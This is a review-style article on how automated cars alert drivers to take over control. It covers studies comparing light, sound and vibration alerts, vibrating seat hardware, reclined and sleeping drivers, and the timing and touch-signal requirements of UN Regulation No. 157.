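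People don't average their experience this neatly, and a startling moment can affect the whole rating. The score would then reflect how startled they were rather than how hard the alert was to understand. Chen and colleagues list other weaknesses of ratings: people have to rely on short-term memory, may confuse physical with mental effort, and can't rate processing they weren't aware of. A driver who has heard the same beep many times probably recognises it without noticing any effort.

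Mosaferchi, Mortezapour and colleagues (2025), in *AV-TLX for measuring (mental) workload while driving AVs*, adapted the NASA questionnaire to Level 3 cars. They listed influences on load from earlier research, discussed the list with seven experts, and had nine experts check the questions. In the final version, drivers rate 19 statements, in eight groups, from 1 to 7. Seven statements are about the take-over and 13 are about the automated drive; one counts towards both. New topics include the time budget, repeated requests in simple situations and how well the driver managed the non-driving task.

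Mosaferchi and colleagues tested the new questionnaire on 25 students after a 15-minute simulator drive. During the drive, the students worked on a Rubik's cube puzzle on a tablet and took over three times, with 30 seconds, 5 seconds and 1 minute of notice. Their total scores correlated at 0.6 with their NASA-TLX scores, so the two questionnaires share about 36% of their variation. Ratings of time pressure did not correlate between the two, and neither did ratings of performance. The researchers point out that the NASA-TLX questions were about the whole drive, while the new ones were about the take-over.

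The average was 3.17 out of 7, which the researchers equate with 45 out of 100, close to the 41.8 that the students gave on the NASA-TLX. But the scale starts at 1, so 3.17 is 36% of the way from 1 to 7, and the average for the take-over questions, 3.2, is 37%.

The students filled in the questionnaire once, after the whole drive, so their ratings combine a take-over with 5 seconds' notice and one with a minute's notice. Researchers could instead ask the seven take-over questions after every request. That would separate the effort of the take-over from that of the automated drive, but not the effort of understanding the alert from that of driving again.

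### What happened when researchers compared alerts

Huang, Steele and colleagues (2019), in *Multimodal Cue Combinations*, tested seven alerts made from a light, a sound and a vibration, used alone or together. Sixteen students sat in a simulated Level 3 car. The light was a red circle on the screen that showed the road, the sound was six short bursts at 85 decibels, and the vibration came from two motors on a belt against the lower back. Each alert lasted one second. At each alert, the students braked as quickly as they could, then switched the automation back on and waited about 15 seconds for the next one.

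The students made two drives with 35 alerts each, and on one of them they also had to say which of two road signs they saw at the roadside. The sign task significantly raised their mental load ratings, from 31.8 to 39.6 out of 100. These ratings can't show whether the kind of alert affected mental load, because each drive contained all seven combinations and the students gave only one rating per drive, afterwards.

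The eye tracker recorded pupil size at each alert, but the differences between alert combinations were not statistically significant (p = 0.076), nor was the effect of the sign task (p = 0.54). Judging from the degrees of freedom, this analysis covers only 12 of the 16 students. Huang and colleagues suggest that the sign task was too easy to affect the pupils, and the students did name every sign correctly.

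Response times did differ between the alerts. The students braked after 0.73 seconds on average with all three signals, 0.84 with two and 0.99 with one. They were slowest with the sound alone, at 1.19 seconds, compared with 0.97 for the light alone. Yet they told the researchers afterwards that the light was harder to detect than the sound. If people misjudge which alert they noticed more easily, their ratings of the effort involved may also be inaccurate.

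The method is still promising. The students never had to avoid anything, so very little of the load they rated came from driving. If each combination were tested in a separate drive, the scores would come fairly close to the load of the alert itself.

Chen and colleagues designed their experiment to help cars choose alerts, but it included none. Twenty-five people drove manually in a simulator while memorising sequences of unfamiliar shapes, grid positions or digits shown on a tablet.

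| What they memorised | Items | NASA-TLX | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | 3 | 71.6 | 56% |
| Positions | 7 | 61.4 | 73% |
| Digits | 9 | 53.6 | 83% |

The score varied with the kind of memory task. The researchers infer that driving draws most on the mental resources for shape and colour and least on those for words, in line with multiple resource theory. They suggest that a written word on a display, such as "LEFT!", would add little load for a driver who is resuming control.

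The conclusion depends on the three tasks being equally hard on their own. Chen and colleagues chose the number of items to match the average memory span of ten people in a separate test, which is reasonable. But all the ratings come from people who were driving, so they can't show whether the shapes were harder because of the driving or harder even without it. A written word also doesn't help a driver who is still looking at her phone, however little load it adds once she reads it.

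### Touch on the steering wheel

In *Assessing Cognitive Workload and Driver Performance*, Liu, Shangguan and colleagues (2025) found that the kind of alert made a large difference. They fitted a steering wheel with two soft silicone pads. Each pad contained a vibration motor and eight small air sacs that pumps could inflate to press against the driver's hands. Most people find a gradual push gentler than a buzz, and the researchers expected air pressure to cause less stress than vibration.

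Twenty-seven drivers, with an average age of 25.5, each took over from an automated car nine times, with a different alert each time. The alert was a beep, a touch signal, or both. In four of the nine versions, the touch signal came only on the side the driver should move towards. Each time, the car drove itself for 10 to 15 seconds before alerting the driver to a stopped vehicle ahead, and the driver changed lanes. The drivers filled in the NASA-TLX after every take-over. Because the situation was always the same, differences in the scores should come mainly from the alert.

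| Alert, without direction | NASA-TLX |
|---|---|
| Beep alone | 58.3 |
| Air pressure or vibration alone | 45.6 |
| Beep with air pressure or vibration | 32.1 |

Mental load was 26 points higher with the beep alone than with the beep and touch, a gap more than three times the effect of the road signs in the experiment by Huang and colleagues. That is too large to come from one second of extra effort in recognising a beep. With the beep alone, drivers also began to steer later, came closer to the stopped vehicle, and rated time pressure at 14.1 out of 20 and effort at 13.5. People who notice an alert late have to change lanes in more of a hurry, so much of the extra load probably came from the driving.

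Adding a beep to the touch signal made drivers respond faster, but the evidence that it lowered their mental load is mixed. The overall load score was 13.5 points lower with both signals, but ratings of mental demand and frustration did not differ reliably (p = 0.41 and p = 0.56). Liu and colleagues conclude that the two signals together were easier to notice but did not reduce mental strain.

They also state that air pressure reduced mental demand and frustration more than vibration did, but their results give little support for this. In the four directional versions, load scores did not differ significantly between air pressure and vibration, or between left and right. Drivers went faster after vibration, which the researchers interpret as a sign of anxiety. But the drivers had been told to press the accelerator because the car was slowing down, so the higher speed could equally mean they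 pressed it harder.

Drivers changed to the correct lane every time when the signal was on the right. When it was on the left, 24 of the 27 did so with air pressure and 21 with vibration. Some said a vibration on one side seemed to shake the whole wheel, so air pressure looks more promising for showing direction.

None of these drivers had a non-driving task. A Level 3 driver holding a book would get only the beep, which had the highest load score in this experiment.

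### Where the alert appears, and how much time it leaves

The other experiment in *Your Interface, Your Control* compared two places for a purely visual request. Its 29 drivers searched for shapes or typed city names on a tablet until a warning appeared 7 seconds before a hazard. The warning was either in their line of sight on the simulated windscreen or on a screen to the right of the steering wheel. The drivers rated their load aloud after each take-over.

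The overall score did not differ significantly between the lower screen and the windscreen (p = 0.43), but four of the six separate ratings did. With the lower screen, drivers reported more time pressure, physical demand and frustration, and they thought they had performed worse. They also missed 15 requests on that screen and only three on the windscreen, which may have added to their frustration. The extra load may come from the consequences of noticing a request late, as with the beep in the experiment by Liu and colleagues.

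Averaging the six ratings can also hide a difference like this if researchers don't reverse the performance scale first. A driver who thinks she did well then gets a higher load score, which cancels some of the benefit of her lower frustration. Reporting the ratings separately avoids the problem.

In the electrode experiment, every request combined a sound with a visual message, and the ratings varied with the situation. Drivers felt more time pressure when they had 4 seconds to take over than when they had 12. They also rated city roads with heavy traffic as more demanding than quiet country roads on four of the six scales.

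In *Asynchrony of directional auditory warnings and visual information*, drivers filled in the NASA-TLX after each drive, rating warnings from the side of the free lane separately from those from the side of the hazard. Separate ratings are better than one rating for a mixture, but these drivers were supervising a Level 2 car. Hong and Yang found that whether speech or tones produced the smaller skin conductance response depended on whether lights accompanied the sound.

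These experiments conflict too much to support a ranking of the alerts. Touch combined with sound scored well in one experiment, but that experiment included no light or voice alerts. Hong and Yang tested voice messages, but they measured skin conductance, which reflects arousal, and a calm driver can still struggle to understand a sentence. To compare voice, light and vibration fairly, researchers would have to use the same hazard for each, ask drivers for ratings after every take-over, and record when they first noticed the alert.

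### How much the load before the alert slows drivers

Müller and Abendroth used the detection response task to measure the load of each activity by itself, then checked whether that load predicted response time. In this second study, 56 drivers rode through a simulated city at 50 km/h while they read a text, listened to an audiobook, watched a video, texted or watched the road. The researchers told them to put the activity before the traffic and asked them questions about its content.

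For every take-over request, the researchers used the combination of lights, vibration and tone that had worked best in their comparison of alerts, and they timed responses the same way. The road was straight and had no other traffic, but drivers had to brake or swerve to avoid a collision.

| Activity | Mean response time |
|---|---|
| Reading | 1.64 s |
| Texting | 1.49 s |
| Watching a video | 1.48 s |
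| Watching the road | 1.11 s |
| Listening to an audiobook | 1.10 s |

Drivers responded significantly later when reading than during any other activity. They were also significantly slower when texting or watching a video than when listening to an audiobook or watching the road. Drivers who were reading responded 0.54 seconds later than those listening to the audiobook, and a car at 50 km/h travels 7.5 metres in that time. Audiobook listeners responded as quickly as drivers who only watched the road, even though the alert included a tone.

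Drivers with a higher measured load tended to respond later. The relation was statistically significant, but load explained only 10.3% of the variation in response time (a correlation of 0.32). Predictions based on each driver's exact load would be only about 5% closer than assuming the average response time for everyone.

Part of the remaining 90% of the variation comes from differences between people. The analysis covers 270 take-overs, about five for each driver, and seems to treat them as if each came from a different driver. A driver who is quick in every condition therefore adds variation that load can't explain. Where the driver is looking probably matters too. The three slower activities all drew the driver's eyes away from the road and the two faster ones did not, so some of the apparent effect of load may be the time it takes to look up.

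Müller and Abendroth recommend a combined alert because it also reaches the senses that the activity leaves free. That is plausible, but this study can't confirm it because all the drivers got the same alert. A single tone might have produced the same pattern.

### Choosing the alert from the driver's state

Some researchers want the car to measure the driver's state and choose an alert to suit it. Chen and colleagues propose a model that identifies which mental resources each activity uses, so the car can send the request through those that are free. If the driver is texting, the car would use sound or touch to convey direction instead of words.

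They made a first check of the model against the nine tasks from the earlier experiment, giving each task points wherever it competes with driving. The points don't match people's ratings well. A memory task with numbers gets 4 points, and estimating a length of time gets at least 11. But people rated the memory task as heavier, at 72.9 compared with 62.2, so a car that relied on the points would misjudge which task kept a driver busier.

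*Your Interface, Your Control* also ends with rules for adapting the alert, but the researchers derived them from two experiments with fixed conditions and never tested an alert that adapted. Their recommendation to use the lower screen and a short time budget for hazards in simple surroundings is hard to reconcile with their data. In their experiment, every request on the lower screen concerned a hazard, and in the simpler surroundings drivers responded 0.75 seconds later to these requests than to those on the windscreen, with missed requests counted as 7 seconds.

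Meteier and colleagues built a working system called AdVitam, which records the driver's heartbeat, skin conductance and breathing. The first 90 seconds of the drive, when the driver only watches the road, serve as a baseline. After that, software uses the previous 90 seconds of signals to estimate the driver's fatigue, mental load, emotional state and awareness of the situation every second. When the driver needs to take over, the system shows an icon together with a chime, seat vibration or both.

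To prepare for this, the researchers ran an earlier experiment in which drivers took over nine times, once with each of the three alerts during a visual memory task, a spoken one and no task. They recorded the drivers' body signals before each request, their response time and their largest turn of the steering wheel. In the final test, 35 drivers made two ten-minute trips, each with one take-over. The software chose the alert for about half of the drivers, while the others always got the icon and the chime.

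This design can't show whether the software chose well. Only drivers with the adaptive system could get a seat vibration, so if they took over sooner than the comparison group, the vibration alone could be the reason. The groups were also small, with 17 or 18 drivers each, and were split further because half of all the drivers got extra information about the road during the trip.

The 90-second window is another weakness. If a driver starts a difficult game 20 seconds before the request, 70 of the 90 seconds of data come from before the game. A longer window gives steadier estimates of heart rate, but a shorter one would follow her activity more closely. Simpler signs, such as whether she is holding a phone, could also be quite informative because they affect how soon she can look up and take the wheel.

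A comparison group that always got all three alerts would be a fairer test. The researchers would then have to show that leaving one out has some benefit, such as startling drivers less, and that body signals are good enough to determine when to leave it out.

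## Seat hardware, seating position and legal requirements

Unlike light and sound, a vibration reaches the driver only through something that touches her, so she may not feel it because of her coat or the way she sits. This matters legally because the United Nations rule for Level 3 lane keeping requires an unanswered take-over request to include a touch signal within 4 seconds. Car makers can choose how to provide that signal, and a vibrating seat is only one option.

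### What is inside a vibrating seat

A vibrating seat has small motors held in place by foam and a control unit that switches them on when the automation requests a take-over. The design varied among three seats used in the experiments.

| Seat | Motors | Position | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petermeijer and colleagues, reading, phoning and film experiment | 48 | Cushion and backrest | About 60 Hz |
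| Müller and Abendroth | 21 | 9 in the cushion, 12 in the backrest | About 50 Hz |
| *Multimodal Takeover Requests for Drivers with Hearing Loss* | 9 | Three rows of three | 250 Hz |

Müller and Abendroth built a portable vibration mat that lies on the driver's seat, and designed it for real cars as well as their simulator. The foam is 2.5 cm thick and firm, so that people sit comfortably without sinking in. Each motor sits in a protective plastic tube inside a recess in the foam. An Arduino, a cheap hobbyist control board, switches each motor separately, so the mat can produce both still and moving patterns.

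Like the motors in most phones, the seat motors vibrate by spinning an off-centre weight. The weight takes a moment to reach full speed, which limits how short a pulse can be. At 60 Hz, the weight has time for about 14 turns in a 240-millisecond pulse but only three in a 50-millisecond pulse, and the motor may still be speeding up when the shorter pulse ends.

The nine-motor seat used tactors, in which a coil pushes a small plate against the body, much as a loudspeaker's coil moves its cone. A designer can therefore set frequency and strength separately. These tactors generally cost far more than phone motors, so they suit a laboratory better than a mass-produced car.

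A plain alert hardly needs 48 motors. Having many motors allows detailed patterns, but drivers have made little use of directional patterns. Spreading fewer motors over the cushion and backrest still helps, because the driver can feel some of them if she loses contact with others or if one breaks.

### How strong the vibration should be

Müller and Abendroth used a comfort test to choose the strength of their alert before using it in the simulator. Twenty-one people sat on the mat in a car body without any driving simulation. They felt 12 strengths in varying order, for 5 seconds each, and rated them on a seven-point scale from very pleasant to very unpleasant.

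The distance the motors moved can be estimated from the published settings. For a smooth vibration, the movement in each direction equals the acceleration divided by (2π × frequency)². The table gives acceleration in g, the acceleration of a falling object.

| Voltage | Frequency | Acceleration | Estimated movement | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 V | 30 Hz | 0.3 g | 0.08 mm | Pleasant |
| 1.4 V | About 50 Hz | 1.5 g | 0.15 mm | Middle of the scale |
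| 3 V | 105 Hz | 6 g | 0.14 mm | Rather unpleasant |

The researchers chose 1.4 volts because people rated it midway between very pleasant and very unpleasant. They expected drivers to notice this vibration without being startled.

By this estimate, the motors moved about as far at the middle setting as at the highest, and the main difference was that they vibrated twice as fast at the highest. Skin is also more sensitive to vibration at 105 Hz than at 50 Hz. Because a higher voltage raised both the frequency and the acceleration, the test can't show which one people disliked.

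A comfort rating also doesn't measure how weak a vibration has to be before a driver misses it. People with nothing to do but wait for a vibration will notice one that they might miss during a film. The later experiment is somewhat reassuring because all 30 drivers took back control while doing a memory task on a tablet, but the simulator's ride was smooth.

Women rated vibrations between 1.2 and 2 volts, a range that includes the chosen setting, as more unpleasant than men did. Müller and Abendroth suspect that body weight rather than sex might explain this. They ran no statistical tests because the group was small. Some people found the vibration very unpleasant in particular parts of the body, most often the back, especially around the kidneys.

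These complaints suggest putting the stronger motors in the cushion. Overall, though, comfort doesn't seem to be a serious obstacle. Most of the drivers in the simulator did not find the alerts disturbing, and those in the experiment with 48 motors gave vibration an average satisfaction score of 0.80 on a scale from −2 to 2, compared with 0.42 for the lights and 0.03 for the beeps.

A car could start with a comfortable vibration and strengthen it only if the driver does not respond, so most drivers would never feel the unpleasant one.

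### When the driver does not feel it

A thick coat weakens fast vibrations more than slow ones. If its padding acted as an ideal spring without friction, the share of the movement that gets through would fall with the square of the frequency at high frequencies. A 250 Hz vibration would then reach the skin at one twenty-fifth the strength of a 50 Hz vibration that was equally large at the seat. Real clothes have friction and weaken fast vibrations less than this, but the frequency the skin is most sensitive to may still not be the best one for a seat in winter.

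Rough roads favour a higher-frequency alert. Most of the shaking that reaches a driver through the seat is at frequencies up to a few tens of hertz, so a 50 Hz alert is easier to confuse with the road than a 250 Hz one. None of the three experiments compared thin with thick clothes or smooth with rough roads. Petermeijer and colleagues added low-frequency vibration to the driver's seat to imitate the road, but their simulator did not move.

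A heavier driver presses harder against the seat's vibration motors, which improves contact. But a motor with an off-centre weight produces the same force at a given speed regardless of load, so it moves a heavier load less. Which effect is stronger probably depends on the foam, and a manufacturer would have to test the seat with people of very different sizes.

Müller and Abendroth's seat had 21 motors, and a driver who leans forward over a laptop can feel only the nine in the cushion. The study on hearing loss used nine tactors, but their position is unclear because the paper places them across the backrest and cushion in one passage and on the backrest in another. If all nine were in the backrest, a driver who leaned forward would not have felt them.

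Some designers imagine seats that turn towards the passengers during an automated drive. The driver would still feel vibration alerts, because the motors turn with the seat, but a vibration on her left would no longer correspond to the left side of the road. Dashboard lights might be behind her. With any type of alert, she would need extra time to turn back before reaching the wheel.

### Drivers who are lying back

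Reclining moves some of the driver's weight from the cushion to the backrest. Ignoring friction, the backrest carries about 42% of the upper body's weight at 25 degrees from the vertical, taken here as a normal angle, and about 71% at 45 degrees. Motors in the backrest should therefore be easier to feel when the driver lies back, while those in the cushion may be harder to feel. Together with the problem of leaning forward, this is a good reason to put motors in both.

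Reclined drivers who feel an alert still have to sit up before they can see the road and reach the controls. In *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, 24 drivers aged 22 to 66 pressed a button on the steering wheel to start the automation, and the backrest tilted back to 45 degrees. During the take-over request, the car raised the backrest for them as the tone and voice message began, and the seat did not vibrate.

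To get the drivers to fall asleep, the researchers told them to sleep no more than four hours the night before, invited them in the evening, and gave them 20, 40 or 60 minutes of automated driving on different days. The drivers also made a five-minute drive during which they listened to a podcast and stayed awake. Scalp electrodes showed that 47 take-over requests woke a driver: 10 from the lightest stage of sleep, 34 from the next and 3 from the deepest.

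Drivers switched off the automation an average of 16.4 seconds after the request began (standard deviation 6.4 seconds). That average seems to include drives on which they were awake. It is about six times the mean take-over time in the experiments that Zhang and colleagues pooled, although the drivers in this study had 30 seconds to take over and an empty, straight road.

Drivers whom the car woke from the two deeper sleep stages had a heart rate about 9.5 beats a minute higher in the first half-minute of manual driving than drivers who had been awake. Their brain waves still showed signs of sleepiness during the take-over. An earlier analysis of the same drives found that the woken drivers also made more driving errors. The researchers attribute the raised heart rate to the stress of having to act while still drowsy, and recommend either not waking people from these stages or giving them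 time to recover before they drive.

The experiment can't separate the effect of posture from that of sleep, because the backrest reclined for every group whenever the automation was on. It also can't show whether the backrest movement helped to wake people, because the tone and voice started at the same time as the movement. Researchers could compare upright and reclined seats with drivers who are awake, and test the same alert with and without the movement.

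### Belts, brakes and other routes

A seat isn't the only way to reach the driver, and several alternatives use hardware that the car already has.

| Route | What the car needs | When it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Seat | Motors, foam and a control unit | Thick clothes, leaning forward |
| Seat belt | A motor that tightens or shakes the belt | Thick clothes |
| Steering wheel | A motor in the wheel | Hands off the wheel |
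| Wristband | A radio link and a charged battery | Driver not wearing it |
| Jerk of the brakes | The brakes that the automation already controls | Slippery road, close traffic behind |
| Light strip | Lights that stay in view in any position | Bright sun, closed eyes |
| Loudspeaker | The car's stereo, with priority over music | Headphones, noise, hearing loss |

The seat belt has an advantage over the backrest because it stays against the driver when she leans forward. She is also almost certain to be wearing it, since a Level 3 car must ask her to take over if she unbuckles. But the belt touches only a narrow strip of the body, and a tug is likely to feel alarming, so it may suit the later, more urgent part of a request better than the start.

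A jerk of the brakes reaches the whole body through any clothing and in any posture. It also gives the driver slightly more time, because braking at 4 m/s² for half a second slows the car by about 7 km/h. However, everyone in the car feels it, and the driver behind sees the brake lights and may brake too. It could also knock a laptop or a hot drink to the floor. A brake jerk is therefore a poor first signal for a planned exit, but a sensible last resort when the driver hasn't responded to anything else.

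Sound is the cheapest alert because every car has loudspeakers. Lights are harder to implement than they seem, because the driver must be able to see them wherever she looks. A wide strip can also cause reflections on the windscreen, which some drivers in Müller and Abendroth's study disliked.

An owner could lay a mat like Müller and Abendroth's on the seat of an existing car, but it would need a signal from the automation to trigger the vibration. It could also cover an airbag in the side of the seat or interfere with the sensor that detects an occupant. Fitting the motors at the factory avoids these problems.

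A driver may not notice that the vibration alert is broken, because she may go months without feeling a take-over request. A dead loudspeaker is easier to notice if she plays music every day. If the control unit or its cable fails, all the motors stop working, regardless of their number. The car therefore needs to test the circuit before each automated drive.

### What Regulation No. 157 requires

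The main legal standard for Level 3 cars is *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers systems that keep a car in its lane on roads with a physical barrier between the two directions and no pedestrians or cyclists. The original version took effect in January 2021 and limited speed to 60 km/h. An amended version, in force since January 2023, allows up to 130 km/h. The UN treaty record lists 57 parties.

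The regulation calls the take-over request a "transition demand" and sets out how it must develop.

| Time since the request began | What the car must do |
|---|---|
| At once | Give a light signal together with sound, touch or both; show a picture of hands and a steering wheel; stop films and other non-driving content on built-in screens |
| By 4 seconds | Add a continuous or repeated touch signal, unless the car is standing still; make the request more urgent until it ends |
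| 10 seconds or later | Begin to stop by itself, change the signal to show greater urgency and switch on the hazard lights |

A touch alert is thus compulsory only for drivers who haven't taken over within 4 seconds. In most experiments the average driver has started to steer or brake by then. The rule therefore alerts a second or third sense in the slow minority, the group for which the evidence for combined alerts is strongest.

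In the first 4 seconds of a take-over request, a car may alert the driver with a light and sound or vibration, but not with a light alone. It doesn't need a voice message.

The regulation is less precise about strength. Light signals must be "adequate in size and contrast" and sounds "loud and clear", but the same list contains no such standard for touch. A maker could apparently comply with a vibration that a driver in a winter coat barely feels. The regulation also does not require a vibrating seat. It explicitly allows touch warnings that slow the car, since it lets a warning begun below 20 km/h bring the car to a standstill. During the automatic stop, the car should normally brake at no more than 4 m/s², but it may briefly brake harder to get the driver's attention.

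A hand on the wheel does not end the request until the car also confirms that the driver is attentive, for example because she is looking at the road or the mirrors. The car does not need this confirmation if she actively steers, brakes or accelerates while holding the wheel, or if she switches the system off. Checking attention is a sensible precaution because drivers' hands often reach the wheel before they understand the situation.

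Screens are a weaker point. The car must switch off non-driving content on its own displays, but the regulation doesn't reach the driver's phone.

### How much time the law gives the driver

For a planned event, such as a motorway exit, the car must issue the take-over request early enough that it could still stop by itself before the event if the driver did nothing. It must also wait at least 10 seconds after the request before it begins to stop. These rules set a minimum time budget, which is the time the car would need to reach the event at unchanged speed. The table assumes that the car holds its speed for 10 seconds and then brakes at a constant 4 m/s².

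| Speed | Distance in 10 s | Distance to stop | Total | Time budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 167 m | 35 m | 201 m | 12.1 s |
| 100 km/h | 278 m | 96 m | 374 m | 13.5 s |
| 130 km/h | 361 m | 163 m | 524 m | 14.5 s |

These budgets are about twice the 7 seconds used in many experiments. Among the experiments that compare alerts, the closest match is the planned exit in Yun and Yang's, where the request came 15 seconds ahead.

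For an unplanned event, the car must issue a take-over request as soon as it detects the problem and keep driving safely in the meantime. It must avoid any collision that it can safely avoid, and brake or swerve by itself if a crash is imminent. At 130 km/h, its sensors must reliably recognise objects at least 150 metres ahead, a distance the car would cover in 4.2 seconds. If the car detected a wreck only at that distance, the compulsory touch signal might come just before the crash. The car therefore has to brake by itself, because the request can't be the main protection against such a wreck.

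The car in the standard simulator scene, which issues a take-over request 7 seconds before a collision and then continues at 120 km/h, would not meet the regulation. The experiments still show which alerts drivers notice, but their collisions are weak evidence of how often a compliant car would crash. If a driver misses a request, a compliant car is more likely to stop on the motorway with its hazard lights on, possibly in a traffic lane if it can't safely reach the hard shoulder.

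### Is the driver able to respond?

A car approved under Regulation No. 157 must monitor whether the driver is available and in a suitable position to drive, even before a take-over is needed. It must issue a take-over request if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the seat belt. The regulation sets no maximum backrest angle, so the manufacturer must show that the car can detect whether the driver's position is suitable.

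To count as available, the driver must have met at least two criteria in the past 30 seconds, such as blinking, moving her head deliberately or touching the controls. If she has not, the car warns her immediately and requests a take-over no more than 15 seconds later. Up to 45 seconds could therefore pass between a sleeping driver's last sign of alertness and the request, and the car would not begin to stop for at least another 10 seconds.

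Drivers in the sleep study had 30 seconds to respond, but a car under the regulation may begin to stop after 10. If their response times followed a bell curve, about five in six drivers would have needed more than 10 seconds. A manufacturer could make the car wait longer, since the regulation sets no maximum, but the car would still have asked the driver to take over long before the end of a 20-minute nap.

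The regulation also requires the system to pass a self-check before it can start, and to issue a take-over request after any failure that stops it from meeting the requirements. On a strict reading, that includes a failed vibration motor if the car has no other touch signal. The driver would then have to notice the request by sight and sound.

Each car must also record take-over requests and their causes, how the driver ended the automation, and every time the car began to stop by itself. These records could become the best evidence from real roads. They are timed only to the whole second, which is too coarse to compare two alerts that differ by a few tenths of a second. But they could show how often drivers ignore a request until the car stops, which simulator averages tend to hide. National laws determine who may see the data.

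### Newer rules

Later changes to the regulation have mostly concerned other matters. A 2025 amendment dealt with restarting the system and with lane changes, according to *UN R157* (2025) on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations.

In June 2026 the UN forum for vehicle regulations approved a broader regulation, the first global rules for automated driving systems (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft, numbered 185, on 30 July. It will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the parties object, so it can't take effect before the end of January 2027.

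By contrast, the new regulation relies more on the maker's safety management, a documented argument that the car is safe, and reports from cars in use than on pass-or-fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). This could make research on alerts more important. A maker that must argue that its drivers will notice a request would need evidence about coats, posture and slow responses, whereas a fixed rule requires only that the touch signal come within 4 seconds.

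Under the new rules, some systems will still need a user to resume control on request. *The UN GTR for ADS*, a blog post by the vehicle-security company Autocrypt, reports that these systems must check the user's readiness before handing over. A proposed amendment, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026), would exempt lane-keeping systems approved under the new regulation from the old one. Makers might then have two legal routes for similar cars.

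The 4-second touch requirement does not automatically apply to cars sold in the United States. In January 2026 the US road safety agency, NHTSA, invited comments on a parallel draft in *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) to inform the American position and any future domestic rules. Countries that have signed the agreement behind that draft are expected to put it through their national procedures for adoption, but may then decline it.

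### Cars on the road

Few Level 3 cars have reached private drivers. Honda leased 100 Legend saloons with a traffic-jam system in Japan from 2021, Mercedes-Benz began selling its Drive Pilot in Germany in 2022, and BMW followed with the 7 Series in 2024. Mercedes-Benz gives its drivers 10 seconds to take over, the minimum wait that Regulation No. 157 requires before a car may begin to stop.

Some cars on sale have vibrating seats but are not Level 3. General Motors' Super Cruise, for instance, lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on mapped roads and can vibrate the seat to get their attention, but they must watch the road throughout. A separate regulation, *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), published in the Official Journal of the European Union, covers such supervised systems. Their drivers should already be looking ahead, so their experience with a vibrating seat is a poor guide to how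 it would work for someone absorbed in a film.
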